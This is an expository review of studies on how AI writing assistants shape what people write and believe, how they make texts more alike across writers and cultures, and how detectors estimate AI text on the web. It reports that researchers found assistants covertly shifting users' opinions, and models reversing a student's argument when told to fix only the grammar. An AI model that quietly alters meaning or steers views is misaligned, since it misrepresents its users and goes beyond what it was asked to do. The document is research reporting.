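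Suggestions sometimes influenced even the writers who rejected them. Two participants who disagreed with the suggestions wrote rebuttals, so the suggestions still determined their topic. Another had planned to stress the benefits of social media but ended up writing about its harms, explaining that the critical suggestions "weren't wrong". Each suggestion may have been reasonable on its own, but the selection shown to the writer was biased.

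### From suggested topics to finished essays

Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 logged sessions from the 2023 experiment to see whether these accounts held more widely. The logs show how the earlier effect may have come about, but because they come from the same experiment, they do not confirm it with new people.

Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds. The researchers estimated from the control group's pauses that suggestions would have been on screen for 72 seconds if that group had had an assistant. The difference of around 40 seconds is a low estimate of the time writers spent evaluating the model's text.

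The researchers then sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics and compared them. They repeated each comparison using only the words participants had typed themselves.

| Relationship measured | Whole essay | Typed words only |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in how common topics were that their frequency in suggestions accounts for | 85% | 51% |
| Additional words on a topic for each suggestion seen about it | 4.4 | 2.0 |
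| Odds of writing on a topic after at least one suggestion about it, relative to none | 4.0 times | 1.65 times |

An increase in odds can sound larger than the matching increase in chance. If a topic had a 20% chance of appearing, multiplying its odds by four would raise that chance to about 50%, and multiplying them by 1.65 would raise it to about 29%.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the suggestions, because the writer's text also influences the suggestions. The model continues whatever the writer has just typed, so someone who starts a sentence about cyberbullying will see suggestions about cyberbullying. Bhat and colleagues say their work is "not strictly causal".

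The comparison between groups is firmer evidence because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. It shows that the assistants changed what people wrote about, although the effect of a single suggestion is uncertain. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone, and people with the favorable one devoted more to worldwide connections. In the critical group, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of suggestions and 14.5% of the essays. Participants typed about half of the essay text on those topics themselves.

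### Opinions on the page and afterwards

The original experiment, which had 1,506 participants, also measured the opinions in their posts. Jakesch and colleagues recruited another 500 people to judge whether each sentence argued that social media was good or bad for society. Participants with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it was good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad. The average post moved by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5).

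Part of the shift came from hurried participants accepting whatever the tool suggested. Those who finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38 on a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good). But those who took four to six minutes, ample time for five sentences, still moved by 0.20. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and about a quarter of participants accepted none.

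A survey after the task found a smaller change in attitudes. In the control group, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). The assistants therefore changed the text more than twice as much as the opinions people reported afterwards. The change in the text matters more for what later models learn, because a post stays online even if its author's opinion changes back the next day.

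The researchers in the 2023 experiment had not recorded participants' attitudes beforehand, and they couldn't tell whether writing with the assistant mattered or whether reading the same arguments would have been enough. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) addressed both problems in two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before they collected the data.

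*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone, another received inline suggestions of about 24 words that favored testing, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing without the tool. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of the group with suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than those of the group that wrote alone, equivalent to nearly half the group moving one full step toward that position.

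The inline suggestions had a stronger effect than the list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the model's views into their own writing. The result fits that explanation, but timing may also have contributed, since participants could skim the list once and forget it, while the suggestions returned every time they paused to think.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words. This group may differ from the rest because its members chose not to accept suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, however, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, this group probably contained a larger share of opponents of the model's view than the control group did, which would make a shift toward that view harder to detect.

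The second experiment measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants with the assistant moved from their earlier positions toward those it suggested, while the control group did not.

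Some participants read a warning about the bias before they wrote, and others learned of it straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Judging from the interviews, this may be because writers who are warned that the suggestions lean one way still aren't given the arguments the tool left out. Even a writer who follows the warning and accepts only sentences they have checked and found true may still produce a one-sided essay. Most participants didn't notice the lean anyway. According to Science News, about three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

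The surveys came soon after a short writing task, so how long the change in attitude lasts is unknown. Dolan reports three explanations that the researchers could not tell apart. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from what they have written, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall for a while. The last effect would probably fade fastest. The participants were also all writing for a study, so they had nothing to lose if a post misrepresented them.

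### Assistants that nobody has biased on purpose

The experiments show what inline suggestions can do when they all push one way. Ordinary email programs don't contain a hidden instruction to attack social media, so a normal assistant should have a smaller effect on opinions. Some of the process would probably be the same, because a neutral suggestion still interrupts the writer and is still easier to judge than to replace with new wording. The overall effect depends on whether the model leans consistently. If its leanings were random, they would pull writers in different directions and largely cancel out across many texts.

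There is good evidence that the changes AI models make to a text are not random. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to improve human-written posts on contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. They scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) before and after the edit. One of Google's Gemma models moved posts toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism, and models from other developers mostly moved them in the same direction.

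A model's stated opinions only partly predict how it will edit, with a correlation of 0.41. For example, the models gave favorable opinions of atheism when asked but tended to make posts about it less favorable when editing. A company that tested its assistant only by asking for its opinions could miss this.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also worked out how a small bias could grow in a network of people who read one another's edited posts. In the simplest version, a post expressing opinion x reaches readers as mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the opinion the model pulls toward and 1 − m is the strength of the pull. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the model pulls toward 0.8 with a strength of 0.1, and people give 20% of the weight to their original opinion and 80% to what they read. One edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.53. But readers absorb the change and pass it on, and opinions eventually settle at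 about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large as that from one edit. The calculation does not forecast how much a bias will grow, because it assumes that the model edits every post and that everyone publishes the result unchanged.

In the editing test, the original writers never saw or approved the edited posts. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary assistants with people who could edit what the assistants wrote. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political proposals and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the writer's rating, bullet points or full text. The researchers asked the writers to edit this paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

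Writers changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. Yet readers who didn't know how the paragraphs had been produced rated the writers using AI as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they would not want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, disclaimers about such effects did not reliably change how often people edited the AI text or preferred it.

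Heavy AI use can instead make writing more neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a chatbot. Essays by those who relied on it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. These participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people without a firm view may have relied on it more.

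The two results are compatible, because an ordinary assistant's effect on an opinion may depend on whether the writer has stated it. In the UK study, the model always received the writer's position and tended to make it more forceful. A person who asks a chatbot for a whole essay may give it no position, and the essay may then present both sides and dilute the opinion that person holds.

Even when asked only to correct grammar, a model can change what a text means. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models student essays from 2021, together with comments from a human expert. One student had argued that since the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". A model told to fix only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The edit removed the "perhaps" and reversed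 the student's reason, which no longer supported the conclusion.

None of these three studies gave writers inline suggestions from an unmodified model and then surveyed their attitudes. There is fairly strong evidence that ordinary models change the meaning of a text, but only indirect evidence so far that they change what the writer believes. The inline experiments also used models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which are several generations behind those in current products. If people accept suggestions partly because the prose is good, they may accept suggestions from better models more often.

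### Influence that leaves no copied words

In the 2023 experiment, the median participant with an assistant accepted 28 words in a 112-word essay, so the human share was 75% by word count. But writers themselves typed almost half of the additional words associated with each suggestion, and a count of accepted text would miss those words.

Counting words can also overstate a tool's influence. When a tool completes "I look forward to hearing" with "from you", it supplies two words but changes nothing. People in the 2023 experiment accepted more text from assistants that shared their views, so some of the copied sentences expressed opinions they already held. For ideas and opinions, though, a word count will usually be too low, because it leaves out any topic, framing or rebuttal that the writer took from a suggestion but typed out in full.

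Comparing people who saw a suggestion with people who didn't can reveal some of what the word count misses. Welzel and Vincent (*Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, 2026) asked 47 people to complete two writing tasks about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They compared every response with the suggestion for that task, even when the writer hadn't seen it, as Wiles and Horton did with their hidden drafts.

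Seeing the suggestion raised the overlap in vocabulary only from 0.093 to 0.108, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity in sentiment between the two texts rose from 0.040 to 0.092, while a standard measure of similarity in meaning showed no reliable change. The study was small and tested many outcomes, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Of the 47 participants, 28 said they would have answered differently without the suggestion, but someone who measured only similarity in meaning would have found no clear influence.

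Some influence may outlast the writing session. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) reports that, in more than a million hours of recordings, words ChatGPT favors, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in spontaneous speech after the chatbot's release. Speakers may have picked them up from the chatbot, from AI-assisted articles or from one another. A person who has absorbed a model's vocabulary will also use it when writing with every AI feature turned off, and a record of accepted suggestions would miss that influence.

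## Whether AI-assisted texts become more alike

Texts converge when the differences between texts by different authors shrink. To test for this, researchers have to compare writers with one another, because a tool can change every text without making the texts more alike. If it made one writer blunter and another more polite, for example, their texts might become less alike. The AI-drafted job posts became slightly more alike. Most experiments on essays and stories also find convergence, but studies of published text disagree, partly because some of them measure something other than convergence.

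### How researchers measure similarity

Suppose two residents write about the library's Friday hours, and each asks a tool to make the sentence formal.

| | First resident | Second resident |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | The library shuts early on Fridays and the kids miss the story hour. | I work late, so I only get to the library on Fridays. |
| Rewritten | The library's reduced Friday hours are a regrettable change for local children. | The library's reduced Friday hours are a regrettable change for local workers. |

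The most direct way to measure similarity is to count shared word sequences. The two rewritten sentences each contain ten three-word sequences and share nine of them, while the typed sentences share none.

Another common measure is vocabulary variety, and its simplest version is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The typed sentences score 0.85 and 0.92. Both rewritten sentences score 1, because neither repeats a word. By this measure the tool made the writing more varied, even though the two sentences now differ by only one word. The ratio measures variety within one text, not between authors. Pooling each pair of sentences better reflects the change, with the ratio falling from 0.72 for the typed pair (18 different words out of 25) to 0.54 for the rewritten pair (13 out of 24).

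Researchers also compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts. The usual score is cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A tool that changes two texts in the same way can raise this score without making the texts differ any less from each other. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but an example with two shows how this happens. Suppose one text is at (1, 0) and another is at (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. If a tool adds (1, 1) to both, perhaps by making both more formal and more cheerful, they move to (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their similarity rises to 0.8, but the straight-line distance between them is still 1.41.

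Researchers can score every text on a single feature, such as complexity, and measure how widely the scores spread. They usually report the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation and so makes changes in spread look larger. When variance falls by half, the standard deviation falls by only about 29%.

### When style converges and content doesn't

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues tested what happens when a model polishes text that people wrote. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT.

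The rewrites mostly kept the content. Across all the collections of text in the study, 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. But the rewrites varied less in complexity than the originals, and the paper reports that the variance fell by 21–50%. In one exception, the variance rose by about 23% when the researchers asked Llama 3 to fix the syntax and grammar of the abstracts.

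A similarity score for a whole text can miss small edits that change its meaning. The grammar edit that reversed a student's argument about self-driving cars changed only a few words, and an edit like that could easily score above 0.95. The result is therefore good evidence that the rewrites stayed on the same subject and told the same story, but weaker evidence that they made the same claims.

AI-assisted texts can also become more alike in content while their wording stays varied. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) report a trial in which people edited AI-assisted short stories until the wording was about as varied as in stories written without AI. By most embedding measures, which reflect plot and style as well as wording, the AI-assisted stories were still more alike.

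In their opinion article *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) distinguish between convergence in language, in perspective and in reasoning. They worry about all three but grant that some standardisation helps people understand one another and may reduce prejudice against nonstandard dialects. Standardising the format of meeting notes is harmless, for example, unlike standardising people's opinions of the meeting.

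### The first experiments

Padmakumar and He ran an early controlled test in 2023. As Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model post-trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more similar to one another and less varied in words and content.

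Doshi and Hauser gave some short-story writers ideas that a model had generated. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more alike. This convergence is hard to notice because each writer sees a better story, and the repetition is visible only to someone who reads many of them.

### Indian and American writers

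As texts become more alike, they may move toward one culture's style. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each wrote about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday, then an email asking for time off, which made 472 texts in total. Sixty-five participants received inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. Without being told to be Western, the model often suggested pizza or sushi as the favorite food and Christmas as the festival.

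The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). Similarity between texts from the same country also increased, but by less (d = 0.26 in India and 0.33 in the US).

These figures don't show which group's writing changed more, so Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. The suggestions moved Indians' writing toward Americans' unassisted style (d = 0.22) more than they moved Americans' writing toward Indians' (d = 0.12).

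Some essays written with the tool lacked the specific cultural details found in essays written without it. One Indian participant without the tool described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps, while a participant with the tool accepted text about family gatherings, joyous celebrations and warmth. Another participant without the tool explained how to cook biryani in the Malabar style with nutmeg, while one with the tool praised the dish for its "rich flavors and spices".

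The tool's suggestions made it harder to identify a writer's country even from emails, a task that involved no food or festivals. This suggests that the convergence did not come only from changes in subject matter, such as Indians writing about pizza instead of biryani. A program that guessed the writer's country was right for 82.9% of emails written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of the assisted writers.

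Corrected grammar doesn't explain the result either, since errors fell by similar amounts in both countries. The two groups did converge in vocabulary, because the suggestions made Indian participants' word choice more varied and raised their type-token ratio to the American level.

The experiment was small, and its statistical tests overstate how certain the results are because they treated every pair of texts as a separate observation. The 2,784 comparisons between unassisted Indian and American texts came from only 53 people. In their own trials, Jo and Raghavan used a method that avoids this problem. The Indian participants also did paid work on an international platform, so they may have known American culture better than most Indians do, which would make the measured effect too small.

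Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict writers' traits from their original writing, then ran the programs on AI rewrites of that writing. Accuracy fell by about six points on average. For age group it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from chance. In their new errors, the programs more often labelled writers as older, male or Democratic. A program may associate formal wording with age, so these errors don't mean that the rewrites expressed the views of those groups.

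According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the study, the rewrites weakened the link between pronoun use and extraversion but not the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism. So some signs of who wrote a text survive a rewrite. Losing the others protects people who don't want strangers to profile them, but also makes writing less useful to psychologists who look for early signs of illness.

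### What happens when models revise essays

Abdulhai and colleagues compared how 86 students revised their essays on self-driving cars with how models revised the same drafts, using the same expert comments. The students made small changes that moved their essays' embeddings in many directions. The models made larger changes that mostly moved the embeddings in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. When told to make minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%.

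Essays can all change in the same direction and remain as far apart as they were, as the example with two numbers shows, so a shared change in tone is not enough to show convergence. The experiment in which 100 people wrote about money and happiness provides more direct evidence. On a plot of the embeddings, essays by people who relied heavily on the chatbot formed a tight cluster, while those by people writing alone were widely scattered.

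Of the 55 people with access to the chatbot, 28 used it lightly, and their essays were about as scattered as the control group's. Twelve of the 55 refused to generate any of their essay with it. People chose how much to use the chatbot, which weakens the comparison. The essays were also compared on a t-SNE plot, which can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

Inoshita and colleagues measured which features of an essay converge. They took 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US Electoral College and had GPT-5 mini produce three new versions of each, using different instructions. The model also wrote 1,375 essays from scratch, bringing the total to 6,875. GPT-5, a larger model, then scored every essay on several features. The table shows how much the variance of each score changed compared with the students' originals.

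| Feature | "Please improve" the essay | Detailed instructions on argument | Rewrite "in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (how clearly the parts connect) | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

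Variance in cohesion fell by 70–78% according to the paper's abstract, and by 68–78% according to its detailed results. Much of this drop came from weak essays getting better, which few teachers would object to. After the request to improve, the least cohesive third of the essays rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, and the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12.

The results for structure are more worrying. The average originality score of the 34 most original essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05, while the least original essays improved. Some of that fall is probably statistical, because a group chosen for extreme scores tends to score closer to average the next time. Even so, a student who organises an essay in an unusual way seems to risk losing some of that originality by asking a model to improve it.

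The perspectives score reflects how many viewpoints an essay discusses and how well it combines them. A higher variance means that essays differed more in this respect, not that students expressed a wider range of opinions. If a model added the same two counterarguments to half the essays, the variance could rise while the content became more alike. Most of the original essays also scored near the bottom of the scale, so their scores could vary little until the model raised some of them.

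A vague request made the essays more uniform in depth of argument, while a request to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments nearly doubled the variance in depth. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that convergence depends on how people use a model and is not built into AI. Their results support this for depth, but the essays became more alike in cohesion under every instruction they tried. No student chose, rejected or edited any of the changes, so the figures describe what a model does to essays when nobody intervenes. The scores also came from one OpenAI model rating another's work.

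### Pooled results and lasting effects

Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people creating with generative AI and people creating alone. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that they found a statistically significant increase in similarity with AI overall. The increase was largest when people had to generate ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was small but statistically significant in comparisons of real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common.

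De Rooij and Biskjaer compare this to fixation, an effect in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of different ideas. A printed example affects only the people who see it, while a popular chatbot can give similar examples to millions of people at once.

A few of the studies later gave participants new creative tasks without AI, and people who had used it still produced more similar work. If this effect lasts, variety would not return immediately when people stopped using the tool. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence preliminary because it comes from few studies. The effect fits the finding that words ChatGPT uses unusually often have spread into speech, although picking up a word is a much smaller change than having fewer kinds of ideas.

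### Mixed results from published text

Published text can show whether the effects found in experiments are large enough to appear in ordinary writing. Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance in text complexity across about 318,000 Reddit stories, 80,000 computer science abstracts and 380,000 local news articles. The variance declined in all three groups after ChatGPT's release.

The timing fits AI use better for the abstracts than for the news articles. The variance among abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, but it fell nearly three times as fast afterwards, and the share of AI-written abstracts helped predict the variance in later months. AI use also helped predict the variance among Reddit stories, but that test used the previous 20 months of both series to predict each new month. This meant estimating about 40 numbers from 63 months of data, so the test could easily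 have fitted noise. Among news articles, the variance dropped sharply as soon as ChatGPT came out, but AI use did not predict it. Few reporters could have changed how they wrote that quickly, so the drop may have had another cause.

Kosch and colleagues, however, report that prose did not become more uniform across 14,262 papers presented between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. Vocabulary variety, adjusted for length, rose by 19% between the 2021–2023 papers and the 2024–2026 papers, a larger change than between any earlier pair of three-year periods.

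As the library example shows, a rise in variety within each paper is weak evidence about whether papers resemble one another. Kosch and colleagues also tested this more directly by drawing 25 papers at random from the same year and measuring the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of them. The share was about 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, between 0.42% and 0.45% in each year from 2021 to 2025, and 0.39% again in 2026.

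This pattern does not match AI use well. The increase began three conferences before authors could have used ChatGPT, and it disappeared in the year when AI use was probably highest. The increase is also small enough for minor errors to matter. In an early version of the analysis, many of the most widely shared phrases in the 2020 papers came from the publisher's copyright notice.

The CHI papers show AI's influence on particular words. "Delve" became about nine times as common between 2022 and 2024, including in papers that never mentioned language models, then fell back to its old level by 2026. "Underscore" kept becoming more common. Authors may have dropped "delve" once people began to treat it as a sign of AI writing, or newer models may use it less. Either way, counting words that used to signal AI writing is an unreliable measure of convergence.

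Results for news articles are similar. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 33,000 articles from 2018 with 29,000 from 2024. One measure of vocabulary variety rose, and two others differed no more between the two years than between random halves of the same year's articles. Words typical of AI rose from 0.23% to 0.35% of the text. Fitterer and colleagues found no evidence that the articles had become more alike, but they doubt that measures of vocabulary variety could detect such a change in so large a collection.

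Some people's writing seems to have moved away from AI style. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, studied 2,100 people who posted on the chat platform Discord both before and after ChatGPT's release. They measured how much better a recent model could predict each person's messages than a model trained only on older text could. By their classification, 18% of the people moved toward AI style, 21% kept away from it, and 41% changed moderately while writing more about AI. The remaining fifth fit none of these groups.

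In the Discord messages, the average score for AI-like style rose by 23% by mid-2023, then fell 18% from its peak, which would put it almost back where it began. Doshi and Li suggest that people began avoiding the style because it had become stigmatized. That is plausible, but they did not ask people why their style changed. Some of the people they call "Resistors" may never have used AI and had no reason to change how they chatted.

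### How much variety editing restores

In most of the experiments, writers either chose whether to accept suggestions or had a model rewrite their text without them. Jo and Raghavan instead let people ask a chatbot for anything and keep working on the result. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera from a fixed list of features. Half of the participants in each trial had access to GPT-5 mini. Some participants could get a bonus for originality, and the others could get one for quality.

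Most people with access to the model asked for at least one complete draft, 91% in the story trial and 83% in the pitch trial. The drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with some version of "I woke up in". By the embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final submissions were. Participants had replaced or reworked much of what the model first gave them.

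AI-assisted texts did not regain all of their lost variety. In 19 of 28 comparisons across the two trials, they remained significantly more alike than texts by people writing alone. In the pitch trial, rewarding originality made texts more varied on six of seven embedding measures. In the smaller story trial, most of the differences were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

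People rewarded for originality still used the chatbot but copied less of its text. In the story trial, they also spent up to 50% more time writing prompts, with little benefit, so most of the recovered variety probably came from their own writing. Stories by people who kept relatively little AI text were about as varied as those by people without AI. However, participants chose how much to keep, so writers with unusual ideas may have been the ones who kept less.

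The bonus for originality went only to the top quarter of entries. People writing emails and reports usually get no such bonus, so they have little reason to put effort into originality. Experience with AI didn't seem to help either, as people who had used it more tended to keep more of its text.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked whether people can restore their own style to an AI draft by editing it. The 81 participants chose kinds of writing in which they cared about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some texts alone. For others, they listed a few details, received an AI draft of about 150 words and edited it for at least two minutes.

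Baumler and colleagues compared the texts using embeddings designed to recognise an author's style. Editing moved the drafts toward the participant's own unassisted writing by about half a standard deviation and away from AI style by slightly less. The texts moved closer to their own editor's style than to other people's. But they remained much closer to AI writing than to their editors' unassisted writing, and they were more similar to texts that other people had edited than to what the same person had written alone.

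Participants mostly didn't notice this difference and rated their edited texts as equally representative of their personal style. They may have judged by features that the embeddings don't capture, such as whether the vows expressed what they felt, and readers might agree with them. But writers who think a text sounds like them have no reason to keep editing, so asking people to personalise a draft will leave much of the AI style in place.

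These participants used invented details for privacy, and someone writing real vows would probably spend more than a few minutes on them. Editing may therefore restore more of a writer's own style when the writer cares about the result. It presumably restored less on the job platform, where most employers barely changed their drafts.

### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest disagreement, between the CHI and news studies and the experiments, arises largely because they use different measures. A model that replaces repeated words with synonyms raises vocabulary variety in each text. If it chooses the same synonyms for everyone, it also makes the texts more alike. Agarwal and colleagues observed both effects in the same group of Indian writers. Vocabulary variety can therefore rise while texts converge, and in the CHI and news studies, only the CHI phrase counts test directly for convergence.

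Averaging over published text also dilutes the effect. Suppose one in five authors uses AI, and similarity scores match those from the Indian and American texts: 0.48 for two unassisted texts and 0.54 for two assisted ones, with about 0.50 for a mixed pair. Only 4% of pairs would then be two assisted texts, and 32% would be mixed. The average over all pairs would rise from 0.48 to 0.489, about a seventh of the difference that the experiment found. Changes in topics, authors and fashions could easily hide a rise that small, even if AI affected every user as strongly as it affected the participants.

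The task matters because some tasks have more good answers than others. People writing a short story can change the setting, the plot or the narrator, while people pitching a camera in about 100 words have to mention the same zoom and colors. This may be why participants in Jo and Raghavan's trials restored varied wording to their stories but not to their pitches. It also fits de Rooij and Biskjaer's finding that convergence was strongest when people had a defined problem to solve. Many office emails are more like the camera pitch than the story.

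Studies also differ in how much control they give the writer. Models that revised essays on their own produced some of the largest shifts, while light chatbot use produced almost none. Inline suggestions fall somewhere between these cases, since writers can ignore them but see them again at every pause. Results from one setup therefore don't reliably predict results from another, even when the model is the same.

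How varied AI-assisted texts are probably depends more on the kind of model than on the company that made it. Fitterer and colleagues note that in Padmakumar and He's experiment, essays written with InstructGPT were less varied than those written with a model that had not had the same post-training. Consumer writing tools generally run on models with post-training, and switching between them may not add much variety. Dolan describes a separate comparison in which 22 chatbots gave answers more alike than those of 102 people, even though a typical chatbot was at least as creative as the average person.

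Newer models write better but not necessarily more varied text. GPT-5 mini is far more capable than InstructGPT, but its first drafts for different people were still more alike than the texts those people later submitted.

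## How much of the web is now written with AI

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million web pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. In October 2026, they reported an estimate that 23.6% of these pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had generated or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%), up from almost none before 2022.

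Few publishers label AI text, so estimates of its share of the web rely on detectors, which are programs that classify text as human or AI-written based on its wording. Detectors make mistakes, which researchers handle in different ways. Researchers also count different kinds of pages, which is the main reason estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from 9% to 50%.

### Correcting for detector errors

Visokay and colleagues used two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars. Open Pangram was trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to write predictably. It can misclassify human-written text that is familiar to models from training. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) found that their program, which uses Binoculars, classified a website hosting the Bible as mostly machine-written.

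A detector flags most AI pages (its detection rate) and a few human ones (its false-positive rate). The share of all pages that it flags is therefore:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 26% of pages as AI-written, and it wrongly flags 2% of human pages and catches 90% of AI pages. The true share of AI pages is then (0.26 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 27%. The two shares are close because the errors partly cancel out, with false alarms adding about 1.5 percentage points to the flagged share and missed AI pages subtracting about 2.7.

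False positives matter most when AI text is rare. A detector with a 2% false positive rate would flag 2% of pages on a web with no AI text. Correcting for a detector's error rates also works only for large collections, because it estimates how many flags are wrong, not which ones. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the correction can't show whether the detector was wrong about this story.

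Visokay and colleagues measured false-positive rates by running both detectors on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when the web had so little AI text that nearly every flag was an error. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The errors clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. The researchers also checked 20,100 of the pre-2022 pages with Pangram's commercial detector. It flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

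The detection rates came from texts whose authorship was already known. On one large collection, each detector caught about 72% of the fully generated English texts. The researchers then extended the formula to let error rates vary by language and page type, and weighted the results to represent all eligible pages in each snapshot.

The correction is least reliable for pages with no English, because Open Pangram caught only 36% of the AI text in a non-English test collection. Suppose it flags 8% of such pages and wrongly flags 2% of the human-written ones. The true share of AI-written pages would be almost 18% if the detector caught 36% of them, but about 9% if it caught 71% on the real web. The test texts came from models released around 2023, so nobody knows how well the detector recognises newer models in these languages.

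The overall estimate depends most on the assumption about how the detectors' error rates changed over time. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Across 15 versions of the analysis that used this assumption, the estimate for August 2026 was between 22.3% and 24.2%. With no shift it was 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. In a smaller pilot, the researchers let the false-positive rate keep changing, and the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. This assumption fitted the pilot data about as well as a single shift did.

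A rise in flagged pages can mean either more AI text or more false alarms, and it is hard to tell which. False alarms could have increased if people have picked up phrases from models in their writing, as some seem to have done in speech. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore too narrow, though "about a quarter" is still the best available estimate.

Visokay and colleagues used two detectors, but their estimate depends mostly on one of them, Open Pangram. In recent snapshots, the other detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, and they describe Binoculars as close to uninformative on these pages.

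### Why lightly assisted text is hardest to detect

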